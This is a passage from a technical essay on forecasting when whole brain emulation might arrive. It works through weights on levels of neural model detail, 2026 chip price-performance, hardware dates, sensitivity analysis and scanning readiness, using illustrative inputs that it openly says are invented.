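| Result three times as likely if spiking models suffice | 56% | 25% | 19% |
| Result only 1.5 times as likely | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Three times as likely, with a 50% chance of applying to humans | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| The previous row followed by the layer 4 result | 34% | 38% | 28% |

The weights in the last row are within four points of their starting values, so on these judgements the two studies nearly cancel out. None of the evidence distinguishes between compartmental and molecular models, so the ratio between those two weights has not changed from the forecaster's initial guess.

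The update is smaller for an emulation that learns. If the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that spiking models are good enough for learning, given that they are good enough for short-term behaviour, the starting weight for learning is 15%. The original threefold result raises it to 28%, even though the experiment didn't test learning.

### From flies and small circuits to people

The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, but size is only part of the problem. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding and grooming because researchers already knew the sensory inputs and motor outputs. In the grooming circuit, the signal passes through only one intermediate cell between the sensory neurons and the neurons that carry the command out of the brain, so small errors have little opportunity to build up. Holding a conversation depends on signals that circulate through many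 regions for minutes, and on connections shaped by years of learning.

The layer 4 circuit has cell types closer to those of the human brain, but it is only a small piece of mouse cortex. Arkhipov and colleagues replaced almost all of the rest of the brain with random background activity and simulated a few seconds at a time. Errors that are harmless in this setting might matter once the circuit's output returns to it through other regions, though connections with those regions might also correct errors that an isolated circuit cannot.

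Redundancy might make coarse models more accurate for humans than for flies. A fly has only one of the key grooming neurons on each side of its brain, so a model that gets that cell wrong may get the behaviour wrong. In the human cortex, many neurons often share a task, so a model's errors in individual neurons could average out, unless it makes the same error in every cell, for example by leaving out NMDA currents.

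We may learn more from a spiking model's failure in flies than from its success. If an accurate model of a simple reflex needs neuropeptides, a human emulation probably needs some form of neuromodulation too. If a spiking model gets the reflex right, human thought might still depend on computation in the branches of pyramidal cells, which the reflex does not test. Shiu and colleagues also had a wiring diagram for almost the whole fly brain, while no human equivalent exists.

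Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "detail-first" strategy that would produce better evidence. Researchers would record the activity of worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, then map the wiring and molecules of the same individuals, and use the data to find out which details a faithful emulation needs. In the fly, it would be useful to build a compartmental model from the existing wiring diagram and test it on the same 164 predictions. If it corrected most of the spiking model's errors, compartmental models should get more weight. If it made the same errors, that would strengthen the case for spiking models, at least for reflexes.

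## A weighted forecast worked through with late 2026 inputs

To turn weights on levels of detail into a forecast, a forecaster also needs a budget, a price trend and an estimate of when scanning and neuroscience will be ready. The example below uses prices from late 2026 and simple arithmetic. The weights and several other inputs are invented, so the example is only an illustration. Readers can substitute their own inputs and see how far the dates move.

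The forecast uses the starting weights from the Bayesian example: 30% on spiking models, 40% on compartmental models and 30% on molecular models. Molecular models differ greatly in how much computation they need, so the forecast splits their 30% into 20% for models that track metabolites and 10% for models that also track the states of protein complexes. Success means reproducing short-term behaviour. The project has $1 billion for a computer that runs one human brain in real time. The 2008 roadmap estimates that this takes 10^18, 10^22, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP/s for the four kinds of model, in the order above.

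### What a dollar buys

Nvidia's H200 delivers about 2.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic, more than its successors. Nvidia lists 67 trillion FLOP/s for the H200 and 80 trillion for each chip in its GB200 system, and its rack total for the GB300 works out to about 83 trillion per chip. But the newer chips also cost more. Dividing their low-precision speeds by the performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports gives prices of about $37,000 for the GB200 chip and $42,000 for the GB300 chip.

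| Chip | 32-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Price (2025 dollars) | FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 67 | 26,000 | 2.6 × 10^9 |
| GB200 | 80 | 37,000 | 2.2 × 10^9 |
| GB300 | 83 | 42,000 | 2.0 × 10^9 |

So in 32-bit arithmetic the GB300 provides about a quarter less compute per dollar than the H200. The example uses 2.4 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar, which is within the table's range. At that rate, a billion dollars buys 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

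Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives a growth rate of 49% a year, which implies a decade time of 5.8 years. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, put growth at about 30%, which implies 8.8 years. The two estimates differ in method as well as period. In a comparison of leading data-centre chips, Epoch AI divided the price of an eight-chip server by eight, whereas the newer series counts only the price of the chip itself and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. The example uses a decade time of seven years, which is between the two estimates.

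A tenfold gain every seven years may be too optimistic for 32-bit arithmetic. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, reaches 130 trillion FLOP/s per chip according to Nvidia, less than twice the speed of the H100, which came out in October 2022. At a constant price, that would be a tenfold gain about every 14 years. A Rubin chip would have to sell for less than about $50,000 to offer more 32-bit speed per dollar than the H200.

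But an emulation's limit may be memory bandwidth rather than 32-bit speed. An H100 reads its fast memory at about 3 terabytes a second, a GB300 at 8 and a Rubin chip at 20. That is a tenfold gain about every five years, before any change in price, so seven years may be pessimistic if bandwidth is the bottleneck. Memory capacity has grown too, and a billion dollars' worth of GB300s would hold about 6.6 petabytes, more than the 1 to 3 petabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a human-scale model.

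### Hardware dates and their median

The compartmental tier needs 10^22 FLOP/s, about 4,200 times what the budget buys, or 3.62 orders of magnitude more. At seven years per order of magnitude, the wait is 25.3 years from late 2026, which gives a hardware date of 2052. The next table shows the same calculation for every tier, with the two published growth rates for comparison.

| Tier | Weight | FLOP/s | Shortfall (orders of magnitude) | Date, D = 5.8 | Date, D = 7 | Date, D = 8.8 |
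|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | 30% | 10^18 | −0.38 | 2025 | 2024 | 2023 |
| Compartmental | 40% | 10^22 | 3.62 | 2048 | 2052 | 2059 |
| Metabolites | 20% | 10^25 | 6.62 | 2065 | 2073 | 2085 |
| Protein complexes | 10% | 10^27 | 8.62 | 2077 | 2087 | 2103 |

The spiking date is in the past because a billion dollars already buys 2.4 times the required speed.

The median hardware date is the first date by which the cumulative weight reaches 50%. At D = 7, the cumulative weight is 30% in 2024 and 70% in 2052, so the median is 2052. The published growth rates would move it to 2048 or 2059.

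A median taken from a few separate dates can stay the same as the weights change and then jump. Raising the spiking weight from 30% to 49% leaves it at 2052, and raising it to 51% moves it to 2024. A forecaster who gives spiking models 60% therefore has a median hardware date that is already past. This means the forecaster thinks computing is probably no longer the obstacle, not that emulation is overdue. The cumulative chances are more informative than the median: 30% by 2040, 70% by 2060 and 90% by 2080.

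Correcting for omitted costs and low efficiency pushes the dates later. Our World in Data notes that purchase prices leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. If these and the servers doubled the cost of each chip, every date would move 2.1 years later. If a machine ran at 2% of its peak speed, roughly what Fugaku achieved on the mouse cortex, every date would move 12 years later, and the spiking date would be 2036.

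### Why averaging the requirements goes wrong

It is tempting to combine the tiers before converting them to dates, by averaging the four requirements and looking up one year. The weighted average is

0.3 × 10^18 + 0.4 × 10^22 + 0.2 × 10^25 + 0.1 × 10^27 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP/s

The shortfall is then 7.6 orders of magnitude, which puts the date at about 2080. But the forecaster's own weights imply a 90% chance that the hardware arrives before 2080.

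The protein-complex tier has 10% of the weight but contributes 98% of the average, so the other tiers could be off by a factor of ten without making much difference. If the forecaster adds a one-in-a-million chance that emulation requires simulating every molecule, at 10^43 FLOP/s, the average rises to about 10^37 FLOP/s and the date moves to 2157, even though 99.9999% of the forecast is unchanged.

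The average FLOP/s is how much computing a project should expect to buy if it had to pay for whatever turned out to be necessary. A date, however, depends on the logarithm of the requirement, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Averaging the logarithms gives 21.9 and a date of 2051, which is close to the median but still doesn't show that the dates for the tiers are decades apart.

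Averaging computing power instead of requirements leads to the opposite mistake, a date that is far too early, because a few runs with extremely high values account for nearly all of the average. In Sandberg's model, 5% of the price curves exceed 3.0 × 10^46 MIPS per dollar in 2100, so the average must be at least 1.5 × 10^45, while the median is 7.7 × 10^20.

The remedy in both cases is to convert each possibility into a date first and combine the probabilities afterwards.

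### The spread inside a tier

The 10^22 FLOP/s requirement for compartmental models assumes 10,000 compartments per neuron. The 2025 hardware scenario uses five, which lowers the requirement to 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and moves the hardware date from 2052 to 2032. Because the weights are unchanged, the compartmental tier still contains the midpoint of the distribution, so the median moves with the hardware date.

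| Compartmental model | FLOP/s | Hardware date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 compartments, synapses updated only on spikes | 3.2 × 10^17 | Already past |
| 5 compartments, fixed time steps | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2032 |
| 500 compartments, fixed time steps | 4.3 × 10^19 | 2036 |
| 10,000 compartments, fixed time steps | 6.1 × 10^20 | 2044 |
| Roadmap's level 5 | 10^22 | 2052 |

Choosing between the second row and the last moves the median by 20 years, while raising the spiking weight from 30% to 60% moves it by 28 years. The definition of a tier can therefore matter about as much as its weight. People who agree on whether compartments are necessary may still get dates decades apart if they define the tiers differently.

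One solution is to spread the compartmental weight evenly over the orders of magnitude between 1.4 × 10^19 and 10^22. The range takes 20 years to cross, so its 40% becomes 2% a year from 2032 to 2052. With 30% from spiking models, the total reaches 50% in 2042. The median also responds more smoothly to changes in the weights. Moving ten points from spiking models to molecular ones now delays it by five years, to 2047, whereas before it would have had no effect.

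Sandberg and Bostrom note that an emulation might also use different levels of detail in different parts of the system. If the model had to track metabolites in 1% of the brain and only compartments in the rest, the requirement would be about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP/s and the hardware date 2059, 14 years earlier than if it had to track metabolites everywhere. The date then depends on how much of the brain needs the finer model, and nobody has estimated that share.

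### Which uncertainty matters most

The budget and the decade time, D, are also uncertain. We can compare their effects with that of the level of detail by writing the hardware date as t0 + D · G, where G is the shortfall in orders of magnitude. An error of one order of magnitude in G moves the date by D years, and an error of one year in D moves it by G years.

The forecast uses seven years for D and, to keep the numbers round, four for G, which corresponds to these weights and a budget of about $330 million. The standard deviation of the requirement is three orders of magnitude, the spread of the four tiers around their mean. The standard deviation is one order of magnitude for the budget, slightly more than Sandberg's range of a million to a billion dollars implies, and 1.5 years for the decade time.

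| Input | Standard deviation | Effect on the date | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 3 orders of magnitude | 3 × 7 = 21 years | 84% |
| Budget | 1 order of magnitude | 1 × 7 = 7 years | 9% |
| Decade time | 1.5 years | 4 × 1.5 = 6 years | 7% |
| All three | | 23 years | 100% |

The effects add up to 34 years, but independent errors partly cancel, so their combined effect is the square root of the sum of their squares, or √(441 + 49 + 36) ≈ 23 years.

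Better hardware forecasts would therefore help very little. If the forecaster knew the decade time exactly, the standard deviation would fall from 23 years to 22. Knowing the budget exactly would have much the same effect, but knowing the level of detail would reduce the standard deviation to nine years. Funding comparisons of spiking and compartmental models of the same circuit reduces uncertainty about dates much more than funding studies of chip prices.

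The decade time mattered more in 2008, when a million dollars bought 9.6 orders of magnitude less computing than level 5 requires. The same 1.5-year error would have moved the date by 14 years. The decade time still matters for the finest tiers. Its uncertainty alone gives the protein-complex date a standard deviation of 13 years, but adds almost no spread to the spiking date.

### Adding scanning and neuroscience

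The forecast also needs a probability that both the brain scan and the neuroscience are ready. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this probability is 10% by 2040, 40% by 2060 and 70% by 2080. If their readiness is independent of the hardware's, the chance that brain emulation has arrived by a given date is this probability multiplied by the probability that the hardware is ready.

| Year | Hardware ready | Scan and neuroscience ready | Arrival, if independent |
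|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 2060 | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| 2080 | 90% | 70% | 63% |

If readiness rises steadily between these years, the chance that emulation has arrived jumps from 42% to 54% in 2073, when the budget first covers a model with metabolites. The median arrival date is therefore 2073, 21 years after the median hardware date. If readiness keeps rising at the same pace after 2080, hardware is the last requirement met in about 31% of cases. It came last in 56% of Sandberg's successful runs, so the invented readiness figures delay emulation more than his scanning and neuroscience delays did.

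Nobody has good data for this column. A forecaster who accepted Schons's date of the late 2040s would have to put far more than 40% on readiness by 2060, but one who gave weight to the late end of his range might put less.

### When the inputs depend on one another

Multiplying the two columns assumes they are independent, but both depend on the level of detail that emulation needs. If it needs protein complexes, it needs both a faster computer and a scanner that can find those complexes. That scanner might have to image the hundreds of molecular labels that Schons worries about. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one set of images of a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution takes up 1 to 1.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes), so a hundred labels would take up a hundred times as much.

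The forecaster can handle this by giving each tier its own chance of readiness. The figures below are also invented, and their weighted averages match the previous table.

| Year | Spiking | Compartmental | Metabolites | Protein complexes | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 20% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| 2060 | 60% | 45% | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| 2080 | 90% | 75% | 50% | 30% | 70% |

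By 2060 the budget covers spiking and compartmental models, so the chance of arrival is 0.3 × 60% + 0.4 × 45%, or 36%, compared with 28% when hardware and scanning were assumed to be independent. By 2040 only the spiking tier counts, and the chance is 6% instead of 3%. By 2080 it is 67% instead of 63%. Early arrival becomes more likely because scans are easy in the same worlds where hardware is cheap, so both obstacles tend to be overcome together or not at all.

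Readiness could instead be less likely for coarser models, because they require more understanding of the brain. If readiness by 2060 were 20% for spiking models, 40% for compartmental models and 60% for both molecular tiers, the average would still be 40%, but the chance of arrival would be only 22%.

A forecaster can set limits without knowing whether the dependence is positive or negative. The chance of arrival cannot exceed the smaller of the two probabilities or fall below their sum minus 100%. That leaves 0% to 10% by 2040, 10% to 40% by 2060 and 60% to 70% by 2080. Assumptions about dependence therefore matter most for the 2060 figure and little for the 2080 one.

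Budgets might also depend on the requirement. Governments would probably pay more for a computer if experiments had shown that a billion dollars was not quite enough. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of requirement and budget, the combined standard deviation of the hardware date falls from 23 years to between 19 and 20, because more money goes to the expensive tiers. Spending on AI adds another link, because it pays for the chips and perhaps also for software that speeds up neuroscience.

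### The same forecast as a Monte Carlo run

A Monte Carlo version of the hardware forecast would pick a tier according to the four weights, then draw the budget and the decade time from bell curves centred on $1 billion and seven years, with the standard deviations used above. The dates for each tier would vary around the date in the table by about 7 years for spiking models, 9 for compartmental models, 12 for metabolites and 15 for protein complexes. The result can then be calculated from a table of the normal distribution without running the simulation.

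A modeller could also drop the tiers and draw the logarithm of the requirement from one bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. Sandberg did something close to this with his levels.

| Method | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2080 | Between 2030 and 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tiers, one date each | 30% | 70% | 90% | 0% |
| Four tiers, uncertain budget and decade time | 33% | 66% | 87% | 14% |
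| One bell curve over the requirement | 31% | 65% | 89% | 22% |

The three methods agree within five percentage points at each of the 20-year marks, and their medians all lie between 2051 and 2052, but they differ in the years between those marks. The method that uses one date per tier puts no hardware date between 2030 and 2045, though a slightly larger budget or a model that needs slightly less compute would put one there. The bell curve assigns 22% probability to those years because it gives weight to requirements between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP/s whether or not any plausible model needs them.

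A simple mixture shows the weights but leaves out the uncertainty around each date. A Monte Carlo model includes that uncertainty, but its weights can be implicit in the chosen mean and spread, and readers who want to put more weight on spiking models have to rerun the program. A Monte Carlo model that draws the tier from stated weights and reports each tier's results separately avoids both problems with little extra work.

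With a hundred thousand runs, the error from random sampling is a fraction of a percentage point, which is negligible compared with the effect of choosing five compartments rather than 10,000. Both versions also assume that funding exists, because the randomly drawn budgets vary but are never zero.

### Reporting the probability of "never"

The four tiers have so far shared 100% of the weight, which assumes that one of them suffices. The Allen Institute similarly writes that scientists now consider human emulation a matter of when, not if, and probably a few decades away. A forecaster who is less sure needs to reserve some probability for the case where no tier suffices.

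Suppose the forecaster gives 5% to a finer level and 15% to "never". The other 80% goes to the four tiers in the old proportions, so their weights become 24%, 32%, 16% and 8%. Even the roadmap's next requirement, 10^30 FLOP/s, would have a hardware date of 2108, so the 5% adds nothing before then. Using the readiness figures for each tier gives these chances of arrival:

| Year | One of the four tiers suffices | Unconditional | If emulation ever arrives |
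|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| 2060 | 36% | 29% | 34% |
| 2080 | 67% | 54% | 63% |

The last column divides the unconditional figure by 85%, the chance that emulation arrives at all. A reader who saw only "63% by 2080" could not tell which column it came from, so the forecaster should print the unconditional figure with the 15% chance of "never" beside it. Readers can then work out the conditional figure or substitute their own chance of "never". A mean date would be useless because no number of years corresponds to "never".

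The readiness figures reach 70% by 2080, and the forecaster has to say whether the other 30% represents later dates or never. In this example it is all later dates, because the 15% already covers the possibility that nobody can ever turn a scan into a working model. If readiness levelled off at 80% instead, the chance of "never" would rise from 15% to 32%, because emulation would also never happen in 20% of the remaining 85% of cases.

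Assuming that hardware keeps improving can also make the reserve too small. If price-performance stopped growing at 10^15 FLOP/s per dollar, about 400,000 times its present level, a billion dollars would never buy enough hardware to run a model with metabolites or protein complexes. The 24% assigned to those models would then be added to the 15% already in the reserve. A forecast should state how much of its reserve comes from each source.

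The example's 29% chance of arrival by 2060 assumes that someone spends a billion dollars on the computer and also pays for the scanning, so the chance of funding needs a separate estimate. If the chance that someone funds both by 2060 is 50%, and is independent of the other inputs, the chance of arrival by 2060 falls to about 14%.
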